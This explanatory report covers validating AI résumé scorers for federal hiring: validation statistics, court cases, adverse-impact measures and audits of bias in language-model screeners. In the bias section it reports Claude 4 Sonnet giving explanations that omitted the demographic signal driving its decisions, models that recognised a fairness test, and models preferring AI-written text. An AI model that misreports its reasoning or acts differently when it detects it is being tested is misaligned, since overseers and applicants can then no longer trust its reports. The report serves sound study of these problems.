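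The objection is fair for particular studies, where the employer's records may show strong restriction, but it seems weaker as a reason to apply a large correction to every study. The size of the correction matters to an agency because, in the earlier example, 79% of recruits would succeed at a correlation of 0.51, compared with 67% at 0.31. An agency should ask a vendor that quotes a figure above 0.5 what the correlation was before correction. SIOP cites the 2022 paper for its claim that validated selection can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. A correlation alone can't yield such a percentage, which also depends on how many applicants an employer can turn away and how much output differs between employees.

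### How courts have read validation studies

The leading case on the quality of validation studies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Black employees of a North Carolina paper mill challenged two general ability tests, the Beta and the Wonderlic, required for skilled jobs. The company had adopted the tests without any study and used a national norm as its cut score, according to LexPlug's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*.

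Shortly before trial, an expert designed a study for Albemarle Paper. Supervisors compared workers in pairs, judging which did the better job, and the expert compared their judgements with the workers' test scores. The teaching notes *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis* point out that the study covered ten groups of jobs near the tops of nine promotion ladders, and that nobody analysed which skills those jobs needed.

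The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because the Court could not tell what the supervisors had been judging or whether they had all judged the same thing. The workers in the study were experienced and white, but the company gave the tests to applicants who were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. The results were also inconsistent. The two forms of the Wonderlic were supposed to be interchangeable, but in four job groups only one form correlated significantly with the supervisors' judgements.

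A year later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court accepted much weaker evidence for a public-service examination. Applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a test of verbal ability that the Civil Service Commission had developed. The supporting study found that recruits with higher scores did better in police training school. The Court considered this sufficient, without evidence that the test predicted performance as a police officer. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that the police should have shown that training results were related to the job. His objection is strong because Test 21 and the training examinations were both written tests, so reading skill may largely explain the correlation.

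The Guidelines, issued two years later, adopt Brennan's view. An employer can use training results as the criterion, but must show that the training is relevant, either by comparing the course with the job or by showing that people who did well in training also did well at work. Now that OPM has removed the Guidelines from section 300.103, a federal agency with only training data might rely on *Davis* to argue that it has met the looser "rational relationship" standard. It would be unwise to justify a new tool with that argument, since the evidence would not show that the tool finds better employees.

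### The rating plan and the scorer

When a language model scores applications against a crediting plan, the agency needs separate evidence that the plan rewards what the job requires and that the model awards the points the plan would give if properly applied. A good plan does not make up for inaccurate scoring, and a model that accurately applies a bad plan will consistently select the wrong people.

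Kupor's August 2026 memo discusses both. If AI drafts a job analysis or crediting plan, officials must validate the draft against the position's actual duties before using it. In OPM's view, an official can rely on the plan to certify an AI-generated score only if the score can be traced to elements of the plan and to the applicant's own responses. Section 300.103 still applies to AI-assisted steps when an agency decides that its tool is not high-impact AI, the federal category that requires extra safeguards.

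A score can be traced to the résumé and still be wrong. A model may point to a genuine line about budgeting and award eight points where an experienced rater would award four. To test the model, an agency would have at least two trained people mark a sample of applications against the plan without seeing the model's scores or each other's. It could then compare the model with the raters, and the raters with one another, on each element of the plan. If the raters agree poorly, the plan is probably too vague for anyone to apply. The agency should check average scores as well as correlations. A model that always awards three points more than the raters correlates perfectly with them, but it will pass people whom the raters would place below the cut score.

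Agreement with human raters is still only indirect evidence that a model's scores predict job performance. Suppose that raters' scores under the plan correlate 0.30 with job performance, and the model's scores correlate 0.80 with the raters'. If the model's departures from the raters are unrelated to performance, its own correlation with performance will be 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. That condition might not hold, and the two figures alone allow any correlation between the model's scores and performance from −0.33 to 0.81. The extremes are unlikely, but to find the real figure an agency has to measure the performance of the people it hires.

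A validation study of an AI scorer can also go out of date in a way that a study of a printed test cannot, because the vendor may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name or screen. Suppose 250 qualified people apply and the agency refers the top 25. Even if the old and new versions' scores correlate at 0.90, the update would replace about eight of the 25 people referred. The Court in *Albemarle* distrusted a test whose two forms gave different results, and the same doubt applies to two versions of a model. The Guidelines set no fixed lifetime for a validation study, so agencies have to judge when to repeat one. A sensible precaution would be to write a fixed version into the contract, keep a set of applications that people have already marked, and rescore them before accepting any update. The agency should also score the same applications several times, since some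 language models give different marks on different runs.

Some scoring systems rely on features that nobody chose. The Merit Protection Commissioner gives the example of a system trained on interviews in which every successful candidate happened to cough, which might learn to treat coughing as a sign of suitability. Services Australia could switch off Vervoe's timing of answers because it knew the feature was there. An agency using a language model often cannot list the features, so it has to look for them by changing one detail of an application at a time and checking whether the score changes.

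Having many features also makes it easy to find patterns that are not real. If a vendor fits a formula with 20 meaningless features to the performance records of 100 employees, the formula's scores will typically correlate at around 0.45 with those employees' performance by chance. For new employees, the correlation will be about zero. The Guidelines warned about this in 1978 and recommended large samples or cross-validation, which means testing the formula on people whose data were not used to build it.

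A feature can pass that test and still be unsuitable for civil service hiring. Living close to the office may predict how long people stay in a job, but it is not an ability, knowledge or skill. A private firm might use it just because it is predictive, but a federal agency needs features it can link to the job analysis.

Vendors often offer a study that they carried out for another customer. Under the Guidelines, an agency can borrow such a study if it meets three conditions:

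- The study clearly shows that the procedure is valid.
- Job analyses of both jobs show that employees do substantially the same major work.
- The study examines whether the scores are fair to each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the agency's labour market.

The fairness condition is about whether members of a group do better at work than their scores suggest. An agency can sometimes use a study that lacks this evidence until it is technically feasible to collect its own. But a study of software salespeople can't support hiring claims examiners, however large it is. The Guidelines also rule out relying on a product's name or reputation, promotional literature, testimonials or how widely other employers use it. By that standard, CodeSignal's account of its work for OPM would not count as validation evidence. The Merit Protection Commissioner makes a similar point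 to Australian agencies, noting that vendors sponsor much of the readily available research. It advises them to ask for long-term evidence from a variety of settings and to consider hiring a third party to evaluate the tool. In both countries the agency remains responsible for the tool it buys.

### Cut scores and rankings

Evidence that a test is related to the job does not show where the pass mark should be. The Guidelines say that employers should normally set it to match the proficiency they ordinarily expect of their workforce. In the Angoff method, a common way to do this, experts picture a worker who is only just competent and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these probabilities. If the estimates average 0.64 on a 50-question test, the pass mark is 32. The mill in *Albemarle* had no such link between its pass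 marks and its jobs.

A cut score set for human raters may not suit an AI scorer. If the software gives higher scores for the same answers, a 70 no longer represents the same level of ability, and the agency has to reset the cut score using the software's scores.

Ranking needs stronger evidence than a pass mark, because the agency is claiming that people with higher scores are better prospects. A clerk may need to type 40 words a minute, but one who types 90 may be no better at the job than one who types 60. In that case, the agency can justify using a typing test to reject slow typists but not to rank the rest. Under the Guidelines, an employer that ranks people by a content-validated test has to show that higher scorers are likely to perform better. Evidence that supports a pass mark may also be insufficient for ranking if the ranking has a greater adverse impact.

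Measurement error makes small differences in rank hard to defend. Suppose a test has a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.90, meaning that 90% of the variance in scores reflects real differences and 10% is noise. The standard error of one person's score is 10 × √0.10, or about 3.2 points, and the standard error of the difference between two people's scores is about 4.5 points. Two equally able applicants would then score a point or more apart about four times in five.

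In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1980), a federal appeals court reviewed an entrance examination for the New York City police. Thousands of candidates had scores within a few points of one another. The court accepted that the examination tested some of the abilities the job required, but held that the evidence did not justify the pass mark or hiring in rank order.

The rule of many has the same problem. When an agency refers a fixed number or percentage of applicants, nobody decides what level of ability is good enough, so the cutoff is only as sound as the ranking. A cut score that experts base on the job analysis is easier to defend because it is at least tied to what the job requires. If an agency can show that its AI scorer identifies unqualified applicants but not that it can rank the qualified ones, it should use the scorer only to screen out unqualified applicants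 and choose among the rest with another assessment, such as a work sample or a structured interview.

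## How is adverse impact measured?

Moving a cut score rarely affects every group equally. To measure the effect, an agency first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass a given hiring step. If 180 of 600 applicants in group A pass, A's selection rate is 30%. If 80 of 400 applicants in group B pass, B's rate is 20%.

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For group B, this is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 1978), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact and a higher ratio as no evidence of it. Group B would have needed 96 passes to reach 0.80.

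Under the Guidelines, a gap too small to violate the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The Guidelines give no formula for significance. Courts took one from statistics after *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Texas grand jury case in which the Supreme Court remarked that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that chance explained it.

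For selection rates, the two-standard-deviation test uses this formula:

*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*m* + 1/*n*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two selection rates, *m* and *n* are the numbers of applicants in each group, and *p* is the combined selection rate. In the example, 260 of 1,000 applicants passed, so *p* is 0.26 and the denominator is 0.028. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by 0.028 gives a *z* of about 3.5. If both groups had the same chance of passing, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 2,400 hiring rounds. The usual threshold is a *z* of 1.96, rounded to two, which would be exceeded by chance 5% of the time.

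### What each measure misses

The two measures can give very different results when the number of applicants changes. The last column of this table shows how many more people in group B would have passed at the combined rate.

| Applicants in A and B | Selection rates | Impact ratio | *z* | Shortfall in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 600 and 400 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 3.5 | 24 |
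| 60,000 and 40,000 | 30% and 29% | 0.97 | 3.4 | 240 |

The impact ratio does not account for group size. In the smallest round, two more passes would lift B's rate to 25% and its ratio to 0.83. If every applicant in groups of 60 and 40 had the same 30% chance of passing, B's ratio would fall below 0.80 about one time in four. An agency that relied on the four-fifths rule alone would repeatedly investigate differences caused by chance.

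The *z* figure has the opposite weakness, because it mixes the size of the gap with the amount of data. With 100,000 applicants, a gap of one percentage point is highly statistically significant. Whether it matters in practice is a separate judgement, and the ratio of 0.97 is not enough to decide it, since 240 people is a lot to turn away for belonging to the wrong group.

The ratio also depends on whether the agency counts passes or failures. If 98% of group A and 96% of group B pass a check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold, but people in group B are twice as likely to fail. Counting failures instead of passes doesn't change the size of the *z* statistic.

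Neither measure shows why a gap exists. The gap might come from biased scoring, a real difference in a skill the job needs, or the agency's recruiting. The Guidelines acknowledge that a special recruiting drive can bring in applicants who are not typical of their group.

### The cut score drives the result

The same test can pass the four-fifths rule at one employer and fail it badly at another, depending on the cut score. Suppose scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and group B's average is half a standard deviation below group A's. If 90% of group A pass, 78% of group B do, and the ratio is 0.87. If 50% of group A pass, 31% of group B do, and the ratio is 0.62. If 10% of group A pass, fewer than 4% of group B do, and the ratio is 0.37.

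The ratio of pass rates can change with the cut score even when the test and the applicants stay the same. A bell curve thins out faster the further it is from the middle, so the same difference in group averages reduces the pass rate by a larger share when the cut score is high. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, if 90% of group A pass, the group averages can differ by 7 points before the ratio drops below 0.80. If 10% pass, a difference of about 1.2 points is enough.

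A vendor's claim that its tool satisfies the four-fifths rule means little without the cut score used to test it. An agency that refers the top 10% of qualified applicants has to recalculate the ratio at its own cutoff.

In a single vacancy, the gap may be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the earlier vacancy, with 250 qualified applicants and 25 places on the certificate, has 150 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. If the tool's top 25 contains 19 from A and six from B, the selection rates are 12.7% and 6%. Group B's chance of referral is less than half of group A's, but *z* is only about 1.7. An agency that tested each vacancy separately could get this result all year without reaching the threshold for statistical significance.

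The Guidelines let agencies look at results over a longer period when the numbers are too small. Four such vacancies together would give a *z* of about 3.4. But adding up the totals can mislead if the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose an agency accepts half of each group's applicants for one job and a tenth for another. If 400 of group A's 500 applicants chose the first job and 400 of group B's 500 chose the second, the combined acceptance rates would be 42% for group A and 18% for group B. The sound method is to compare groups within each vacancy and then combine the comparisons.

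### Each step and the final result

A hiring process with several steps has a selection rate for each step and one for the whole process. The leading case on which rate matters is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of Connecticut's welfare department had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep those positions, they had to pass a written examination, which the state gave to 329 candidates in December 1978.

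Black candidates had averaged 6.7 points less than white candidates, and the state set the pass mark at 65, apparently to soften the examination's effect. Even so, 26 of 48 Black candidates passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The impact ratio was 0.68, and the formula above gives a *z* of about 3.8. Teal and the three others sued after failing the examination, which ended their candidacies.

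About a month before the trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed. It considered past performance, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority, and then took steps to ensure that a significant number of the new supervisors came from minority groups. It promoted 11 of the original 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%). The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

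The two results are consistent because the impact ratio for the whole process is the product of the ratios at each stage. Black candidates passed the examination at 0.68 times the white rate. Among those who passed, the state promoted 42% of the Black candidates and 17% of the white ones, a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.7.

The Court rejected the state's defence by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, so the promotion of other Black candidates did not defeat the claims of the four who had failed the examination. The state still had to show that the examination measured skills a supervisor needs. Justice Lewis Powell replied in dissent that such a claim rests entirely on group statistics, so the employer must be allowed to answer it with other group statistics.

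Powell was right that proving adverse impact requires group figures. But the final figures show whether Black candidates as a group lost promotions, whereas the four plaintiffs had lost their chance at one step. If the examination was irrelevant to the job, it excluded them without good reason, and later promoting other Black candidates did not remedy that. The final figures also fell short of the four-fifths rule, since white candidates' promotion rate was 0.59 of the Black rate, though the difference had a *z* of only 1.7.

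Under the more lenient Guidelines, enforcement agencies would usually not examine the individual parts of a selection process that showed no adverse impact overall. The Court treated this as a policy about which employers to pursue, not a limit on what a rejected candidate could claim.

Checking only the separate steps would also be a mistake. Suppose group B's ratio is 0.85 at each of three steps, a résumé screen, an online test and an AI interview. Every step satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.61. Federal hiring is moving towards such sequences. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) encourages agencies to use "multi-hurdle" assessments, in which anyone who scores below a threshold drops out before the next test.

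### The data and who holds them

To calculate these measures, an agency needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. The Guidelines call for employers to keep records that show the effect of their selection procedures by sex and by race or ethnic group. Applicants usually provide this information on a voluntary form. The employer keeps their answers separate from the application so that the people making selections do not see them.

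Some applicants do not report their race. In *Teal*, 15 of the 329 candidates had no recorded race, and nine of them passed. A cautious analyst would try the assignment least favourable to Teal's claim, in which all nine who passed were Black and all six who failed were white. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate would then be 0.79, so the missing answers could not have raised it to the four-fifths threshold.

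A larger number of blanks can make the ratio very uncertain. If the example of 600 and 400 applicants also included 100 people who gave no answer, 26 of whom passed, the ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 0.93, depending on their race. The extremes are unlikely, but applicants who fear discrimination may well be more reluctant to state their race, so an agency can't assume that the blanks are spread evenly across groups.

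The four-fifths rule compares every group with the most successful one, and a tiny group can easily be the most successful by luck. In *Teal*, three of the four Hispanic candidates passed. If the fourth had also passed, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the white candidates' 79.5% would have fallen just short of four-fifths. The Guidelines reduce this problem by calling for regular calculations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce.

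**Combined traits.** Records kept separately by sex and by race can miss a disadvantage that affects, say, Black women in particular. For example, if 100 people from each group apply and 40 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women pass, women pass at 0.89 times the rate of men, and Black applicants pass at 0.89 times the rate of white applicants. But Black women pass at only 0.60 times the rate of white women or Black men, the most successful groups. The Guidelines do not require this breakdown, although New York City's audit law for hiring software does.

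Selection rates count only applicants, so a process that discourages people from applying can look fair. The Guidelines therefore let enforcement agencies find adverse impact from a smaller gap in selection rates if the employer's actions discouraged one group disproportionately. Applicants who quit partway cause the same problem. If 100 of group B's 400 applicants abandon a recorded interview and 80 of the rest pass, the hiring agency can report a selection rate of 27% by leaving out those who quit, or 20% by counting them. If group A's selection rate is 30%, the ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.89 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.

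In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a case about prison guards in Alabama, the Supreme Court accepted national statistics to account for people missing from the applicant pool. The statistics showed that the state's height and weight requirements would exclude about 41% of women and fewer than 1% of men. This method is hard to apply to a language model that scores résumés, because nobody has national figures on how the population would score.

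If an employer keeps no records and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the labour market, the enforcement agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

These record-keeping duties are still in force but may soon be repealed. On 24 June 2026 the White House office that reviews federal paperwork extended the EEOC's authority for this data collection, without change, to 30 June 2029. DirectEmployers, an employers' association, notes that employers hold the records themselves and produce them only on request, for example in an investigation. The EEOC can still repeal the requirement before 2029. Within two weeks of the extension, the commission's regulatory agenda listed a plan to rescind the record-keeping provisions, separate from its plan for the rest of the Guidelines, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026).

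In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending separate reports in which employers count their existing staff by race and sex. On 8 December it voted two to one to drop the yearly report that large companies file (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026). Those reports helped investigators decide which employers to examine, but they cover employees rather than applicants, so nobody could use them to calculate a selection rate.

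For federal jobs, OPM collects the answers through USAJOBS and calls the resulting records applicant-flow data. In June 2025 it told agencies that it would keep collecting the data but share them only with agencies that had a "justified use case". Agencies may not use the data in workforce planning, recruitment or hiring decisions. The data remain available for legally required reports, and OPM called them critical for discrimination investigations and lawsuits, where they can support an agency's defence or reveal a problem.

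Neither that notice nor the later FAQs define a justified use case, so it is unclear whether an agency that wants to test its AI scorer for adverse impact has one. The Merit Hiring Plan also tells agencies not to use statistics on race, sex, ethnicity or national origin in designing or implementing any assessment. Under a literal reading, an agency could find and report that its scorer passes one group at 0.60 times the rate of another, but could not use that figure to choose a different scorer or change the cut score.

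## What do tests of AI résumé screeners find about bias and consistency?

Few people outside an agency see how its applicants fared at each step of hiring. Researchers therefore test screeners for bias with correspondence experiments, a method from labour economics that needs no applicant records. They take one application, change only a detail that signals race or sex, usually the name, and see whether the decision changes.

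Researchers tested human hiring for bias before they tested AI screeners. In the early 2000s Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks than comparable ones with distinctively Black names. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters repeated the test with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and in 2022 they reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers, again in favour of white names.

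Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the 2022 design with 14 language models as the recruiters. For about 6,000 real entry-level job adverts, they built pairs of candidates who were identical except for the name and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. Only pairs that got different answers can show a preference between the names. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, inviting only the white-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1% of all pairs and nearly 14 standard deviations from an even split.

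### What a name swap leaves out

Tests that change only the name on a résumé isolate the effect of the name. But real applicants from two groups also differ in their schools, past employers and phrasing, so a screener that never received names would pass every such test and could still reject one group at twice the rate of another.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found that removing names, pronouns, titles and colleges from applications barely changed the impact ratios of GPT-3.5's ratings. Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5, once before the details were removed and once after. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race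 and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real hiring decisions involving pymetrics, a vendor whose software recommends applicants based on online games. The games ask for no demographic information, and the vendor tries to remove bias from each model it builds. Even so, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, which a name-swapping test could not have detected. Black applicants submitted about a quarter of their applications to those positions.

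Applicant records have the opposite weakness, because they can show a gap between groups but not its cause, so an agency needs both kinds of test. In the Texas data, Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating of 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often got at least a 4. At a pass mark of 3, the groups were about equal.

### Which way the bias runs

Gaebler's team made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight models rate them. Most of the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. On GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the team reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

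The other much-cited audit of 2024 found the opposite racial bias. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. Across 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and nine occupations, the models favored white names in 85.1% of cases and female names in only 11.1%.

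Those percentages are the share of statistical tests in which one group had a significant advantage, not the size of the advantage, which could be small. The result also depended on which names the researchers used. Common names appear more often in the text that models learn from, so Wilson and Caliskan matched names by frequency. A different way of matching could change whether Black or white names were favored in most of the tests.

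*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which returned to these data, found that studies of hiring tools had reported 75% of their fairness results without any estimate of variability. A tool with an average impact ratio of 0.85 will still fall below the 0.80 threshold for many vacancies if the ratio varies widely from one vacancy to the next.

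Newer models mostly lean the opposite way from GPT-3.5-turbo. None of the 13 models from 2024 onwards that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant race or gender gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training of models to behave acceptably first overcorrected and then improved. They may be right, but they tested only one model from 2023. Gaebler's study used a slightly later version of GPT-3.5, which already rated women and minority applicants higher, though on a different task and with fuller applications. Release date alone therefore probably doesn't explain the change.

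### Why the results conflict

Earlier researchers had found that a sentence telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the gap between demographic groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with bare prompts. They then kept the warning against bias but added details a real prompt might contain, such as the company's name, its location and text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

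The racial gaps depended on the combination of details in the prompt. When the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for written reasoning first removed the gaps, and adding the top-10% instruction brought them back. Deleting the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference.

Claude 4 Sonnet's written explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which the model's decision changed with the demographic signal, and none of the explanations mentioned race or sex. An official reading them would see ordinary remarks about experience.

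Karvonen and Marks found a technical remedy. Inside a model, the difference between applications from two groups corresponds roughly to a direction in the numbers the model computes. They located that direction and set every application to the midpoint along it, which cut the gaps to below 2.5 points. They did this only on open models. The method requires access to a model's internals, so an agency that rents a closed model through a vendor cannot apply the fix itself.

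**Ranking or scoring.** A 2026 study of charitable aid reported that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time and penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. If that held generally, it would explain much of the disagreement between audits. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether it holds in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each field, they gave 12 base profiles 40 different names and asked the models to rate each profile from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision on it, and rank profiles four at a time.

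The reversal did not appear, and no name effect in any field survived a correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, candidates with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names on the five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, at least as much as any name effect. An agency whose software ranks applications in batches should therefore shuffle the order and run the ranking again.

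This null result is compatible with the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found only small gaps with such prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran also turned off written reasoning where they could, and their 12 hiring profiles are a small sample of the jobs people apply for. They had to disguise their ranking test because models shown the same profile under four names nearly always ranked all four equal and, when asked, identified the request as a fairness test.

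A model can favour women in one decision and men in another. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five older models estimate a salary for each version. Every model estimated more for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions also differed in their adjectives, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. When both sexes were given the same adjectives, the name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect. DeepSeek estimated higher salaries for men in this study but was 2.1 percentage points more likely to call back women in Gao's, though the two studies perhaps used different versions of it.

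Adding a name to a résumé can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies. When a man's or a woman's name was added, a Gemini model scored a weak résumé in the fraud category lower, while a Claude model scored a strong human-resources résumé higher.

### The same résumé, scored again

A screener can treat groups alike and still be unfair to individuals if their scores depend on luck. In early 2026 Privacy International, a British campaign group, signed up as an employer on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Its staff posted ten identical adverts for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and two staff members then applied with their real CVs (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

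Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published that July, reports that Talenteria scored the same CV for the legal job anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Staff then told the platform to reject scores below 6, and two of the ten identical legal applications fell below that cutoff. Ten tries are too few to estimate the rejection rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In the technologist round, the platform rejected two applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. Identical scripted answers to its AI interviewer for the legal job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

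Manatal was more consistent with the human-written technologist CV, which scored 28% in eight of ten tries. But a CV that ChatGPT wrote for the same job scored 55% on one try and 78% on another. When staff added a language requirement to the legal job, the candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications.

This test was small, with two applicants and free trial accounts, and Manatal described its AI features as a beta version. Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since updated its models and scoring and now lets recruiters override a match score, but acknowledged that AI evaluation of written material may vary somewhat. It also told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month, so applicants in the same hiring round could be scored by different versions.

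In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models acting as judges reached different final judgments on 39% of résumés, so changing the model can change an applicant's result. GPT-5.1 also gave higher average scores than the other two, so it could pass more applicants where the pass mark is fixed.

Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates at three levels of ability in 17 occupations, using job criteria from O\*NET, the US government's public database of occupations. They wrote each résumé in five ways, for example as bullet points, as paragraphs or in AI-polished prose, and checked that the facts had not changed. Small open models scored every version separately. Rewriting changed the outcome of 29% to 46% of comparisons between two candidates.

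That range overstates how often the better candidate lost. About a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates of equal ability, and a tie that became a narrow lead counted as a change. Some changes also corrected an earlier mistake. Still, the most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, picked the stronger candidate 78% of the time and changed its answer in 30% of comparisons. Larger models may well be more consistent, but Chen and Xiao did not test any.

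### Preference for AI-written text

In Privacy International's test, CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than the staff's own CVs on both platforms, even though nobody had filled in the placeholders. One still had "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" in its education section. This doesn't prove that the platforms favour AI prose, because ChatGPT had written the CVs from the job adverts and repeated their wording, so a keyword filter might have scored them highly too.

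In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models favor résumé summaries they wrote themselves. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use, and had several models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then chose the better of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human one. After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the writing, the researchers estimated the bias of the five larger models at 67% to 82%. This figure is the probability that a model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. At 82%, GPT-4o would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human one nine times.

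The models still chose their own summaries in cases where human judges preferred the human-written one, so better writing does not fully explain the preference. GPT-4o also tended to choose DeepSeek's summaries over its own, so part of the effect seems to be a general preference for machine-written prose, not just for a model's own style.

To test how this would affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues put five people in a pool twice, once with a human-written summary and once with an AI-written one, and had a model choose four of the ten résumés. Averaged over three models, the résumés with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation. They therefore took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places, compared with the two expected without bias.

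Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text reduced its bias only from 82% to 61%. Letting two much smaller models vote alongside it reduced the bias to 30%. But the two small models can outvote the better one, and the researchers did not show that the panel chose better candidates.

The models in the main test saw only the summaries, with no job advert or criteria, so the test does not show how strong the preference would be when software marks a full application against a list of requirements.

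### Human screeners and older tests

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.1 percentage points was larger than the 1.6 points that Kline's team found among human employers, but raw points are a poor comparison because the same gap matters more when fewer applicants are selected. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black names, so a gap of 3.2 points meant that applicants with white names were about 50% more likely to be called back. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's test shortlisted 56% of the hiring profiles, so a two-point gap changes an applicant's chances by only about 4%.

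Human discrimination has also been more stable than bias in language models. A review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which Keita and colleagues cite, found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. The gap in language models changed direction within a few years, so an audit of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's. The gap in a field experiment is also an average over many employers, some more biased than others, whereas a single model applies the same bias to every application it scores.

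It is unclear whether people would have been more consistent, because neither Privacy International nor Chen and Xiao gave human raters the same documents. Privacy International acknowledges that recruiters vary too, but argues that they can at least explain their reasons. They can, but a recruiter who marks someone down for their name is unlikely to give that as the reason.

The software looks less consistent than older tests. A multiple-choice examination marked against a key gives the same answers the same score every time, whatever name is on the paper, though it can still have a large adverse impact, as Connecticut's written examination did in *Teal*. Keyword matching is also consistent. In Chen and Xiao's test, rewriting changed only 4% to 5% of its comparisons, partly because the rewrites kept the key phrases, but keyword matching picked the stronger candidate less than half the time.

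### Which findings apply to government jobs

The Texas teaching applications are the closest match to civil service hiring, because a public employer received them for jobs with published descriptions. The district did not use AI to rate anyone, though, and none of these experiments used a federal crediting plan. Such a plan should narrow the gaps because it limits what can earn points, but nobody has shown by how much.

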